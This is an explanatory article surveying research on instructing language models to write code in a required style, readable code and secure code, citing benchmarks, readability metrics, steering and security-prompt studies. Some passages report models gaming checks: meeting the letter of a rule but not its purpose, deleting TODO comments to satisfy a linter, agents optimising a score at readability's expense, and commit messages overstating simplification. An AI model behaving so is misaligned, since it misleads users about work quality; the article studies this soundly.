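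### The cost to working code

Instructions about style might also make a model worse at the task. In SWE-IF, adding five instructions to a single prompt reduced the number of working programs by just under 6% on the library tasks and by 6.6% on the contest tasks, averaged over the models. These are relative losses, so a model that solved 50% of the library tasks without the instructions would solve about 47% with them. Individual results varied widely. Claude 4 Opus did 2% better on the library tasks with the instructions, while Kimi K2 did 16% worse on the contest tasks.

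The tests may cause part of the loss. One instruction is to use pathlib, Python's modern module for file paths, instead of the built-in open() function. Some tests replace open() with a stand-in, and Zhong and colleagues warn that correct code that uses pathlib can fail them.

In StyleMBPP, by contrast, the share of programs that passed their functional tests stayed roughly stable as rules were added. The difference is plausible because most StyleMBPP rules affect only layout and names, whereas some in SWE-IF change how the program works. For instance, a limit of two branches per function can force a model to restructure an algorithm it would otherwise have written correctly.

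### What further turns recover

Zhong and colleagues also tried giving the instructions one at a time, with the model revising its code after each. This raised the share of programs that met all the instructions by 3 to 4.5 points on the library tasks and by about 8 points on the contest tasks. But it also broke more working code, with an average loss of 9.3% on the library tasks after five rounds. Some of that loss may come simply from repeated rewriting, since each revision can introduce new errors.

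Duan and colleagues gave the model feedback instead. Whenever a program failed its check, they sent it back with the name of the requirement that it had broken and asked for a new version:

| Rounds of feedback | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.0% | 71.2% | 76.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 70.6% | 74.2% | 77.6% | 78.6% |

That is a large improvement for little effort, although some of it may come from the extra attempts. A comparison with plain retries would show whether it does. The last round added only about one point for each model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still failed on about one task in six after being told up to four times exactly what was wrong. The feedback also requires a checker that can detect the failure, and a team that has one can use it to reject bad code outright.

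### How an instruction fails

A failed check doesn't reveal what went wrong, and the remedy depends on it.

Models sometimes miss an instruction. Gunnu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a registration web page with parameterised queries, passwords of at least 12 characters and bcrypt, a method of scrambling passwords before storing them. The generated code uses parameterised queries but accepts a password of any length and stores it as plain text. On the library tasks, the position of an instruction had a small effect. With five instructions in one prompt, Claude 4 Opus followed the first 87.5% of the time and the fourth 84.0%, so moving an important rule to the top may help a little.

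A model's interpretation of an instruction may also differ from the rule the checker applies. Programmers could disagree about whether a loop counts towards "at most two branches per function", so the SWE-IF prompt lists what counts: if, elif and else, for loops, error handlers and match statements. Documentation was the weakest category for five of the seven leading models, perhaps partly because of a similar mismatch. The prompt asks for docstrings in a named style in one sentence, while Ruff's rules for that style cover many details of spacing and punctuation, and a single breach fails the whole program. In such cases, clarifying the prompt should help more than wording it more firmly.

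When two demands compete, the model may satisfy one at the expense of the other. This could happen with the licence notice and the line limit, or when a program meets its branch limit but no longer gives the right answers. Repeating the neglected instruction more forcefully may just make the model break the other one instead. The developer has to say which matters more, or how to satisfy both.

The hardest failure to notice is when a model follows the letter of an instruction but not its purpose, because the check still passes. A function called `process` with the docstring "Processes the data." meets a docstring requirement but tells the reader almost nothing. A model can obey a branch limit by splitting one readable function into six tiny ones that are harder to follow. Huang and colleagues try to reduce this in their training data by having a language model look for loopholes in instructions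 that the trained model satisfied too easily, and then tighten those instructions. But a stricter check isn't always closer to what the developer wanted. One of the resulting rules requires a digit in variable names, which is harder to satisfy than an ordinary naming rule but does little to make code easier to read.

### From line length to "clean" and "safe"

Checkable instructions capture something people care about. Zhong and colleagues compared models' scores on these instructions with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A score that combined working code with instruction following matched the ratings better than either did alone. But the comparison is between whole models, so it doesn't show that a person would call a particular program clean if it passed its checks.

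The benchmarks also contain a few vaguer requests. Duan and colleagues include a category called code quality, which covers demands such as readability. It had the lowest average of their nine categories, at 33.0%, and individual models scored from 2% to 67%. Because GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the code met these demands, the scores partly measure how well each model matched GPT-4 Turbo's standard of quality. Gunnu and colleagues found that security and optimisation were the two hardest kinds of requirement, although their requirements were more specific than "make it safe" and the judge was again a model.

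Besides producing low scores, vague requests lack an agreed checker. When a rule has one, as line length does, a trainer can reward success, a tester can measure the failure rate, and a user can send a bad program back with the reason. For a vague request, all three have to rely on someone's judgement or on a substitute measure that may miss what the request meant. The unsafe email lookup, for example, satisfies four of the six StyleMBPP rules but leaves the database open to attack. It has a docstring, short lines, variable names of at least three characters and no clumsy comparisons.

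## Asking for readable code

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how readable code is, so they use ratings from people, formulas applied to its text, statistical models that predict people's ratings, or scores from language models. The choice of measure can affect how successful a request for readable code appears.

### How far readers agree

Ratings are the most direct evidence of readability, but people often disagree. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) describes a snippet that some developers rated 5 out of 5 and others rated 1. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), Java developers rated code written by a language model, and their agreement was only 0.14, where 1 would be perfect. Agreement was low even among advanced developers, at 0.16, compared with 0.04 among beginners.

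Developers with a shared background seem to agree more about readability. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) reports agreement of 0.78 among Java developers who had all worked regularly on the same codebase. The study designs differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a team may well have a fairly consistent idea of readable code even if programmers in general don't.

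### What the automatic measures miss

Cyclomatic complexity, a formula from 1976, counts the decision points in a function, such as `if` and `for`, and adds one. It ignores names, comments and layout. Comment density is the share of lines that are comments, whatever those comments say. The maintainability index combines several such counts, and Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, give a version that includes comments:

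MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln S + 50 sin(√(2.4 CR))

V measures the program's size by its operators and operands, CC is cyclomatic complexity, S is the number of logical lines, and CR is the comment ratio. A higher index should mean the code is easier to maintain. If nothing else changes, raising CR from 0 to 0.1 adds about 24 points, even when the comments are useless.

These formulas can also give conflicting results. Xu and colleagues gave a range of models 200 programming-contest problems. The Python code from every model had higher cyclomatic complexity than the human code, but all but one of the models scored better than the human code on maintainability.

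Researchers have trained models to predict how readable people will find a piece of code. Buse and Weimer built the first in 2008 from the ratings of 120 people, using 25 features such as indentation and line length. Scalabrino and colleagues later added features of the wording, such as whether comments and code use the same terms. These models predict an average reader's judgement, so they can't represent disagreement between readers.

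It can also miss meaning, as Simões and Venson (2025), in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, showed with a simple test. They took 12 Java classes and replaced the names of variables and methods with the names of vegetables and spices, such as potato and parsley. The results from SonarQube, a widely used static analyser, did not change at all. They also had nine language models score each class from 0 to 100 for readability. These are the changes in score for four of the classes:

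| Class | Scalabrino model | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleSummaryStatistics | −0.7% | −28.4% | −7.6% | −77.8% |
| Month | −1.7% | −10.5% | −3.1% | −31.6% |
| ElementTreePanel | +0.1% | −7.1% | 0.0% | −52.9% |
| HelloWorld | −13.1% | −11.8% | −25.0% | −53.8% |

Language models used as judges respond to nonsense names, which is an advantage over the older measures. But they differ widely over how much the names matter, and some scores changed between identical runs. Simões and Venson collected no human ratings of the altered classes, so it isn't clear which judge came closest to a person's view. Removing the comments, by contrast, lowered the Scalabrino score for 11 of the 12 classes, by as much as 41%, while more than half of the judges' scores stayed the same.

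### Model code beside human code

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, compared code written by models and by people for 2,735 Python tasks. The team, based mainly at Peking University, drew the tasks from 1,000 functions in open-source projects and 1,735 problems on LeetCode, a programming practice website. The human code dated from before 2022. Each of five models wrote one solution per task at temperature 0, from prompts that described the task without mentioning readability. The team discarded LeetCode solutions that failed the tests.

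To score the code, Ye and colleagues built a statistical model that combines features of wording, layout, information content and visual shape. They trained and tested it on 360 snippets that people had labelled readable or unreadable, and it classified between 74% and 78% of the snippets correctly, depending on how many features it used. The next table gives the share of tasks on which a model's code scored higher than the human code:

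| Model | Open-source functions | LeetCode problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 64.7% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 60.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 41.8% |
| Claude 4.6 | 55.0% | 57.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 51.3% | 55.1% |
| All five | 57.5% | 51.2% |

The overall difference is statistically significant but small (an effect size of 0.104), and the scoring model gets about one snippet in four wrong, so the team's description, "comparable", is fair. Scores for the human code also varied less from task to task.

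Similar scores can hide different faults. Two of the researchers went through 1,000 pairs, each consisting of the human solution and whichever of the five models' solutions had scored highest, and recorded what was wrong with the less readable one. Their tallies for the main faults were:

| Fault | Human code | Model code |
|---|---|---|
| Too few comments | 60 | 10 |
| Inconsistent style | 58 | 15 |
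| Excessive complexity | 41 | 48 |
| Poor structure | 24 | 16 |
| Poor naming | 22 | 21 |
| Redundant comments | 3 | 24 |

The groups differ in size and the tallies are small relative to the number of pairs, so they are better evidence for the ranking of faults within each column than for how common each fault is. Still, people clearly tend to leave things out, whereas models tend to add too much. The model code also contained unexplained calls to unfamiliar libraries, several variables with the same purpose, and unnecessary blank lines. Asking for "well-commented code" therefore addresses the typical fault of human code and may make the typical fault of model code worse.

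### Sixteen prompts for each problem

Ye and colleagues then tested how much the prompt matters, using only Claude 4.6. They took 328 short problems from two standard benchmarks and wrote 16 prompts for each, or 5,248 in all. The barest prompt only described the task. Seven more prompts each added one feature:

- a description of style, covering formatting, naming and comments
- constraints, meaning things that the code should avoid or minimise
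- the function's signature, which gives its name and parameters
- a precise description of inputs and outputs
- worked examples
- the category of the task
- a persona for the model to adopt

One prompt included all seven features, and the last seven prompts each left one out. The team scored the 5,024 programs that passed their tests.

| Feature | p-value when added to the bare prompt | p-value when removed from the full prompt |
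|---|---|---|
| Style description | 0.001 | 0.795 |
| Constraints | 0.001 | 0.807 |
| Function signature | 0.239 | 0.003 |
| Persona | 0.287 | 0.281 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature had no effect, and the team counted anything below 0.01 as significant. Style descriptions and constraints each improved readability when added to a bare prompt. Removing either one from the full prompt made no measurable difference, and the signature was the only feature whose removal did. The other three features had no significant effect in either direction. Neither did the persona, so telling the model to be an expert may be unnecessary, at least for this purpose.

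Style guidance may still be useful in a long prompt. The experiment removed one feature at a time, and style and constraints overlap, so each may have made up for the absence of the other. Removing both would have tested this. The effect of the signature is easier to understand, because someone who supplies the function's name, parameters and types has already written part of the code that the scoring model rates. The p-values do not measure how large any of these improvements were.

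When Ye and colleagues used all seven features together to predict the readability score, they explained less than 30% of the variation (R² below 0.3). The figure is low partly because scores also vary from problem to problem. Suppose that an instruction raises every program's score by exactly 1 point, that half of the prompts contain it (as was true of each feature here), and that scores vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 2. The instruction contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1² = 0.25 out of a total of 4.25, so R² is about 6% even though the instruction helped every time. The low R² therefore shows that the prompt is far from the main influence on a score, but a prompt could still produce a worthwhile improvement on a given problem.

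### Classifying a number

Ye and colleagues illustrate a follow-up request with a small function. The first prompt asked for Python code to classify a number. Lightly adapted, with reworded comments and a different parameter name, the model's answer was:

```python
def classify(number):
    # Test for a value above zero
    if number > 0:
        result = "positive"
    elif number == 0:
        result = "zero"
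    else:
        result = "negative"
    # Test for an even value
    if number % 2 == 0:
        parity = "even"
    else:
        parity = "odd"
    # Put the two words together
    output = f"{result} and {parity}"
    return output
```

The user then asked for a more readable version, with no unnecessary comments, no repeated output variants and a clear structure. The model's second version, adapted in the same way, was:

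```python
def classify(number):
    # Zero is neither positive nor negative
    if number == 0:
        return "zero and even"

    sign = "positive" if number > 0 else "negative"
    parity = "even" if number % 2 == 0 else "odd"

    return f"{sign} and {parity}"
```

Both versions return the same text for any number, and a simple count gives:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lines, not counting blank ones | 16 | 7 |
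| Comments | 3 | 1 |
| Decision points | 3 | 3 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 4 |

The first version has an `if`, an `elif` and a second `if`. The second has one `if` and two conditional expressions, each of which also chooses between two paths, so cyclomatic complexity stays at 4. Most programmers would probably still find the second version easier to read. It handles the odd case first and then states each remaining rule in one line. The name `sign` is more informative than `result`. The comment that was kept gives a reason, whereas the old ones described what the next line did. Comment density fell from 19% to 14%, so a measure that gives higher scores for more comments would rate the second version as worse.

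This one example can't show how often such a request works. The request was much more specific than "make it readable". To write it, the user had to read the first version and work out what was wrong with it. Ye and colleagues point out that improving the code later doesn't recover that effort. A beginner might prefer the longer `if` and `else` blocks.

### Rewrites judged by people and by metrics

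Nunes, Nadi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Fixing Maintainability Issues in Real-World Projects*, showed human readers code that models had rewritten. They chose 127 faults that SonarQube had reported in ten Java projects and asked GitHub's Copilot Chat and the open model Llama 3.1 70B to fix them, naming the fault in each prompt. The best set-up, Llama with three worked examples in the prompt, fixed 57 of the 127 without breaking the build, failing a test or introducing a new fault.

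Forty-five computer science students, acting as project maintainers, then compared 51 successful rewrites with the originals. Of their 153 ratings, 91 (59%) favoured the rewrite, 44 (29%) favoured the original and 18 (12%) found no difference. The rewrite got the most votes in 35 of the 51 pairs. The study's abstract reports this figure, 68.63%, as a share of participants, but it is a share of pairs. Deciding each pair by vote also tends to exaggerate a modest preference. If every reader independently had a 60% chance of preferring the rewrite, a majority of three readers would prefer it about 65% of the time.

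This is decent evidence that a model can make code more readable when the prompt names a specific fault. But most of the rewrites failed, and the students never saw those, so a developer who accepts rewrites without testing them should expect worse results.

The results also show that readers do not always prefer code that passes a checker. One SonarQube rule flags comments marked TODO, which programmers leave as reminders of unfinished work. Llama fixed 12 of 16 such cases when its prompt included worked examples that deleted the comment, compared with 2 of 16 without the examples. Yet the students preferred the original in three of the six TODO pairs and the rewrite in only one. Deleting the comment satisfies the rule, but the work remains undone and the next reader no longer knows about it. Across all the rules, Llama with examples fixed the most faults, but the students chose its rewrites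 least often, in 9 of 18 pairs compared with 14 of 16 for Copilot Chat. Those samples are small and cover different mixtures of faults, so the ranking is only suggestive.

Coding agents also make readability changes in real projects. Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, searched about 1.4 million commits (saved sets of changes) by five agents for messages with words such as "readability" and "clarity". Only 0.3% had one. The team then computed code metrics before and after 403 such commits to Python code:

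| Metric | Share of commits |
|---|---|
| Maintainability index fell | 56.1% |
| Cyclomatic complexity rose | 42.7% |
| Cyclomatic complexity fell | 9.7% |
| Lines of code increased | 71.5% |

This is only weak evidence that agents usually make code worse when they set out to make it readable. The maintainability index fell by 3.25 on average, but the median change was only −0.12, so large falls in some of the commits account for much of the average. A commit may also include other work that adds lines and branches, and the metrics have the blind spots that the number example exposes. However, when the team classified a sample of the commits by hand, 42.4% addressed complicated or overlong logic, more than twice the share in an earlier study of human developers. Simplifying such logic should often reduce cyclomatic complexity, but complexity rarely fell, so a commit message about readability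 is poor evidence that the code got simpler.

### Steering from inside the model

Representation engineering changes a model's internal calculations instead of adding text to the prompt. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and the last layer's hidden state determines the scores for possible next tokens. Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, used this technique to steer three open models, with roughly 13 to 15 billion parameters each, towards code with more comments, better names and lower cyclomatic complexity.

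They prepared pairs of programs that differed in one of these properties, such as the same function with and without a comment. They ran both programs through the model, subtracted one hidden state from the other, and looked for the main direction in which these differences varied. Doing this for all three properties at once let them keep the directions at right angles, to reduce interference. While the model runs, they add the directions to its hidden state h:

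h ← h + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the directions for comments, names and complexity, and each c sets how strongly the matching direction is applied. Someone who wants more comments can raise c₁ without retraining the model or rewording the prompt.

Stronger steering made the models more likely to give the right answers to questions about readability, such as whether a program's comment density was high. It also made them worse at picking the correct program from four options. At the settings the team chose as good compromises, correctness fell by 0.79%, 0.95% and 0.28% for the three models.

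Most of this evidence concerns how models answer questions about code. Gao and colleagues also found that steering made a model assign higher probability to readable programs, but they didn't have people rate the programs that steered models wrote. They also didn't compare steering with a plain request in the prompt, so the study doesn't show which works better. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial services don't have.

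Even as a method of control, steering has a limit similar to an instruction's. Gao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance of a correct answer about readability, and the bound levels off as steering gets stronger. With invented numbers, if the chance starts at 60% and steering can add at most 3 to the log-odds, the bound never exceeds 97%. Stronger steering can't turn the bound into a guarantee, and correctness keeps falling as the strength increases.

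### Comments that restate the code

The easiest way to make code look more readable is to add comments. Here is the body of the safe email lookup with two of them:

```python
    # Define the query
    query = "SELECT id, name, email FROM users WHERE email = ?"
    # Execute the query and return the first row
    return conn.execute(query, (email,)).fetchone()
```

Both comments only repeat the line below them, although the code looks careful at a glance and has a high comment density. A single comment such as "Keep the address out of the SQL text so that it can't act as a command" would be more useful, because it explains why the question mark is there and might stop a colleague from replacing it with a formatted string. Comments that repeat the code also have to be updated whenever the code changes, and an outdated comment is worse than no comment.

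Automatic measures can encourage comments that merely restate the code. Comment density and the comment term in the maintainability index rise with any comment, whether or not it adds information. The data used for steering can also contain such comments. One of Gao and colleagues' examples of good commenting explains that a line of Python splits a string into words, reverses them and joins them with spaces, which is already plain from the line itself. A model steered with this data may simply restate its code more often.

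Archibald and Thijssen (2026), in *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, found a related failure when agents cleaned up decompiled code, which is source code reconstructed from a compiled program. They scored the agents on how closely the code, once recompiled, matched the structure of the original program. Scores rose from 0.5–0.7 to 0.85–0.95, but the code became harder to read. In one function, the variable `result` became `rax`, the name of a processor register. The score did not include readability, so the agents had no incentive to preserve it.

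Archibald and Thijssen then designed a score for readability itself. One part of it strips out all comments and measures how predictable the remaining code is to a small language model. Comments therefore can't raise that part of the score, whether they restate the code or explain it helpfully. Telling these two kinds of comment apart requires judging what the reader already knows.

### A cheap lever and a divided audience

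These results can be read as evidence that prompting is useful and takes little effort. Adding a sentence about style improved Claude 4.6's scores when the prompt was otherwise bare. Naming the fault can do more, as the number example and the students' votes suggest. The opposing view is that no wording can control a property that readers judge differently. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a program is revised to satisfy three users, but a fourth still finds it hard to read because it lacks a formal docstring.

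The two views mostly concern different claims. For readability, the compliance rate depends on one more thing:

P(readable | instruction, task, model, reader)

There is good evidence for Shift, averaged over readers. Reliance is harder to establish, because a rate that satisfies one reader may not satisfy another. In the student study, 29% of ratings favoured the original even though every rewrite had fixed a known fault and passed its tests. Nobody can give a Guarantee that code is readable without specifying who will read it.

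A developer can reduce disagreement about readability by narrowing the audience. Agreement was much higher among people who had worked on the same codebase, so a team's own description of readable code probably means more than the word "readable" does to a stranger. The team can also ask for code without particular faults, such as comments that restate the code, variables with duplicate purposes and branches that a simpler expression could replace. Two reviewers are more likely to agree on whether a comment is redundant than on whether a program is readable, and they can count the failures, although code without these faults might still confuse a newcomer.

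## Asking for secure code in a single request

Security depends less on who is reading the code than readability does, so a request for secure code should be easier to evaluate. Yet the published results range from a fall of more than half in vulnerable code to a slight deterioration. The requests differ greatly in how much they tell the model, which is part of the reason. For the email lookup, they might be:

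| What the request tells the model | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing about security | Write a function that finds a user by email address. |
| That security matters | Write secure code. |
| Which weakness to avoid | Prevent SQL injection. |
| How to avoid it | Pass the address as a query parameter, as in this example, and never paste it into the SQL. |
| To check its own work | Review the function for security problems, then fix them. |

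### Requests that leave security out

People rarely mention security when they ask for code. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. A static analyser flagged ChatGPT's code in 1,214 English conversations. Among these, the study's classifier found only six follow-up messages about secure coding.

In *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, a report from the security consultancy IOActive, Flood (2026) gave 27 models and coding products 730 tasks that did not mention security. Automated detectors gave 31.6% of the samples the lowest score, meaning an exploitable weakness with no meaningful protection. The failure rate was 98.8% for rate limiting, which caps how often a client can call a service. Many programmers would call that a missing feature rather than an error, since the task never asked for it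 and a private tool may not need it.

Flood and the other researchers in this field chose tasks that tend to produce security weaknesses. Their baseline vulnerability rates are useful for comparing prompts but probably overstate how often everyday code is vulnerable.

### "Write secure code"

Early experiments were somewhat encouraging. Firouzi and Ghafari asked GPT-3.5 to answer 100 programmers' questions about encryption, and only three answers were free of security violations. When they asked for a "secure" solution, the number rose to 42. Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025) cite that result in *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* and report a broader test, using 202 Python tasks that tend to produce particular weaknesses. They collected ten answers to each version of the prompt and scanned the code with the static analysers Semgrep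 and CodeQL. The sentences they added to prompts included a request to make every line secure, a threat of a fine for insecure code, and a statement that the model was a very security-aware developer. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, putting a security-focused sentence before the task cut vulnerabilities by up to 56%. That figure comes from the best of about a dozen wordings, and the models are now old, but it shows that one sentence can make a large difference.

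Flood tried six levels of guidance on nine models. Higher scores are better:

| Guidance | Mean of nine models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | CodeLlama 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 57.0% | 55.9% | 54.1% | 60.3% |
| "Write secure code" | 55.2% | 61.7% | 51.1% | 53.9% |
| Brief mention of the threat | 56.0% | 59.9% | 54.2% | 54.5% |
| Detailed principles | 56.8% | 60.5% | 54.5% | 55.2% |
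| Examples of secure and insecure code | 58.5% | 61.8% | 59.0% | 56.0% |
| Request to review and fix | 57.0% | 61.4% | 54.2% | 53.6% |

Adding "Write secure code" lowered the scores of seven of the nine models. Only the two Claude models improved, by 5.8 and 3.8 points. Code examples gave the best average, but three models still scored lower than they had at the start.

These results call for caution. The report gives its overall average as 58.9% in one place and 59.8% in another, so a difference of a point or two means little. Its ranking also puts StarCoder2, a small open model, above GPT-5.4. The detectors do not run the code, and they may find less to flag when a model writes less code or code that does not work. The table is therefore weak evidence that a security reminder does harm, but better evidence that the same three words can affect different models quite differently.

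Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, found little benefit from a somewhat fuller instruction. Their system prompt told five models to apply security best practices, guard against integer overflow and produce code ready for production. They ran 50 tasks at temperature 0, with and without it:

| Model | Vulnerable without the prompt | Vulnerable with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% |
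| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% |
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% |
| Mean | 64.8% | 60.8% |

The mean difference amounts to ten programs out of 250, and all five models are old. Authentication and cryptography improved modestly, but memory allocation hardly changed, even though the prompt named integer overflow. In C, `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` reserves memory for n integers, usually at four bytes each. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the product is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4 in 32-bit arithmetic. The program then reserves room for one integer and may write more than a billion.

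Blain and Noiseux's own company makes the detector, COBALT. It first looks for suspicious patterns and then gives the arithmetic to Z3, a solver that searches for values that meet a set of logical conditions. If Z3 finds a value of n that causes the overflow, COBALT counts the weakness as proven. Of the 162 findings without the security prompt, 90 had such a proof and the other 72 were pattern matches. The proofs also assume 32-bit arithmetic, but a typical 64-bit system calculates the size with 64 bits, and there the same n causes no overflow. Blain and Noiseux did trigger real faults with six of the seven findings they tried to exploit, so the detector is not just raising false alarms, but calling some of the findings "proven" overstates the evidence.

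### Roles, standards and warnings

A request can sound more serious without telling the model much more. Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, tested several such additions on 424 Python tasks. Every version told the model that it was a senior software engineer. The table shows the share of usable programs that the static analysers Bandit or CodeQL flagged:

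| System prompt | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Code quality only | 76.3% | 75.0% |
| Secure coding, citing OWASP, CERT and MITRE | 72.6% | 69.6% |
| Secure coding, citing no standards | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Secure coding, with a warning about malicious users | 72.0% | 65.0% |

Citing well-known security standards made no difference to GPT-4o. Its total fall of 4.3 points could be chance, because each figure comes from one answer per task. LLaMA's rate fell by ten points, but the model gave no usable code for 150 of the 424 tasks under the last prompt, compared with 51 under the first. If it declined the riskiest tasks, the remaining programs would look safer even if the model wrote code as before.

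In the study, high-severity findings fell from 20.8% to 13.6% of GPT-4o's total, while low-severity findings rose from 32.0% to 43.5%. Removing severe findings automatically increases the share of everything else, but on these figures that alone would have raised the low-severity share to only about 35%, so the mix of milder findings changed as well. Replacing a serious weakness with a minor one is still an improvement, but a count of flagged files does not capture it.

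Some of the tasks explicitly required unsafe constructs, such as `eval()`, a function that runs text as Python code. Urmi and colleagues checked 15 tasks by hand. GPT-4o removed or replaced a required construct in three of them under the code-quality prompt, and in nine or ten under the security prompts. Removing or replacing the construct may be good engineering, but a user who needs it doesn't get what they asked for. Such tasks also make the flagged rate hard to interpret, because the model may have to ignore the user's request to avoid being flagged by the scanner.

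Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested three security prompts on five newer models, using 1,126 real requests for which ChatGPT had earlier produced code that the analyser OpenGrep flagged. One prompt asked the model to act as a security researcher, which had no consistent benefit. Another stated that "this code has a security issue", although a request for new code may not include any code. Most models had their lowest risk score with the most informative prompt, which listed OpenGrep's findings.

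The risk score is the average severity of the findings, with 5 points for a high-severity finding, 3 for a medium one and 1 for a low one, so it doesn't measure how many there are. A set of programs with ten high-severity weaknesses scores 5. With ten more low-severity weaknesses, the score improves to 3, although the code is worse. The difference in severity between the scanner's report and the original request was not statistically significant either. Prompts changed the mix of weakness types, but only slightly (Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.12). The experiment therefore cannot show whether any of these prompts made the code less vulnerable overall.

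### Naming the risks

*Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster, reports much larger effects. Its benchmark has 1,350 pairs of prompts in nine programming languages, and eight models answered each prompt five times at temperature 1. Experts judged each program with help from static analysers and GPT-5. Under the baseline prompts, more than 56% of every model's programs were vulnerable. Security guidance reduced that rate by 37% (Qwen3-4B) to 45% (Claude Sonnet 4), depending on the model.

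In the pair of prompts shown on the poster, the baseline already asks the model to "ensure that the code is secure", and the improved version adds a list of risks in Python, starting with command injection. At least in that example, the comparison is between a generic request for security and specific guidance. It is unclear whether the 45% reduction is relative or in percentage points. From a starting rate of 60%, a relative reduction would leave 33% of programs vulnerable, while a reduction in percentage points would leave 15%.

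Most studies report only the net change, which can conceal code that the guidance made worse. Ma and colleagues therefore pair each baseline program with one written under the guidance, and define

net safety gain = share improved − share regressed

A program counts as improved if the baseline version was vulnerable and the new one is secure, and as regressed if the reverse is true. Results were weakest for requests that conflict with security, such as one to turn off certificate checks (which confirm that a server is what it claims to be). For these requests, the baseline rate was 52%, regressions reached 19%, and the net gain fell to 0.12.

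If those figures describe the same programs, 31% improved and the vulnerable share fell from 52% to 40%. But random sampling also produces regressions. If 48% of baseline programs are secure, 40% of the new ones are vulnerable, and the two sets are paired at random, the expected share of regressions is 0.48 × 0.40, or 19%, which matches the reported figure. Because tasks differ in difficulty, chance alone would probably produce fewer regressions than that, so the new wording may have caused some of them. Pairing two sets of answers to the same baseline prompt would show how many regressions to expect when the wording does not change.

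When the requested function conflicted with secure practice, the guidance also rewrote the task to remove the conflict. This is sensible advice for a developer, but it changes the goal as well as the instruction.

### What SecureForge's 23% measures

In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University report that leading models produced vulnerable code 23% of the time even when the prompt asked for secure code and listed the relevant weaknesses. In 12.7% of all outputs, the code was vulnerable but passed its unit tests, which check whether individual pieces of code work as intended. More than half of the vulnerable programs would therefore have looked fine to someone who ran only those tests.

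The 23% applies to an unusual set of tasks. The team started from 25 common weaknesses in MITRE's catalogue and had a language model turn the catalogue's examples into ordinary programming tasks, removing any mention of the weakness and adding phrases such as "ensure input is properly sanitized". The team then ran each task on the model under test and kept it only if Semgrep flagged some of the output. This gave 20 tasks per weakness, half for developing better prompts and half for evaluation. The evaluation used ten programs for each of its 250 tasks.

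This method is reasonable for finding a model's weak spots but poor for estimating how often an ordinary request goes wrong, because it excludes tasks that the model always handled safely. Einstein and colleagues also looked at 203 tasks from real sessions with coding agents, and the agents introduced at least one new Semgrep finding in 11% of them. The two rates are not directly comparable because these agents were changing existing projects.

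The instructions behind the figure are weaker than the headline suggests. The "Secure" prompt, printed in the paper's appendix, reminds the model to write production code and gives the example of disabling debugging traces, but it doesn't contain the word "secure". The "CWE" prompt adds that the team will evaluate the code with static analysis, "so be sure to write code that is secure!" Neither instruction names a weakness, though the paper describes the CWE prompt as also including information about the weakness under test, which a separate input field may have supplied.

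The 23% is therefore good evidence that a general reminder leaves many weaknesses in place on hard tasks, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a developer explains how to avoid a specific weakness. Another result in the appendix suggests that such information matters. Models wrote vulnerable code less often when tasks were generated directly from the catalogue's descriptions, with the weakness still in the text, than when they were given the cleaned versions. Einstein and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models respond more cautiously to prompts that look malicious. A simpler possible explanation is that the description warns the model about the weakness.

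### A prompt tuned against a scanner

SecureForge's main contribution is a way to write a more informative system prompt automatically. It needs many tasks that make the model fail, and it gets them by rewording the ones it has. A language model rewrites a task, and the program estimates the new version's failure rate by generating code from it repeatedly. It then accepts the new version with probability

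min(1, new failure rate / current failure rate)

The program always moves to a new task that fails more often than the current one. If the current task fails 40% of the time and the new one 20%, it moves half the time. Because each rewrite starts from the last accepted task rather than the original, the tasks become less like the original while remaining difficult. This is a simplified form of the Metropolis–Hastings method from statistics. In the team's comparison, it was up to twice as successful at finding new failing tasks as repeatedly rewording the same original, and the full process produced 80,000 tasks.

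An optimiser called GEPA then improves the prompt in a loop:

1. The model writes code for some of the tasks under the current system prompt.
2. Semgrep scans each program, and the program scores +1 if it is clean and −1 if it isn't.
3. GPT-5.4 reads the failed code along with the weaknesses and line numbers that Semgrep reported, and proposes a revised prompt.
4. GEPA keeps candidates that do best on some of the tasks, even if another has a higher average, and can merge them.

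The method doesn't change the model's weights, so it works on commercial models through their ordinary interface. Einstein and colleagues put the cost at about $150 per model. A prompt tuned for one model may not suit another.

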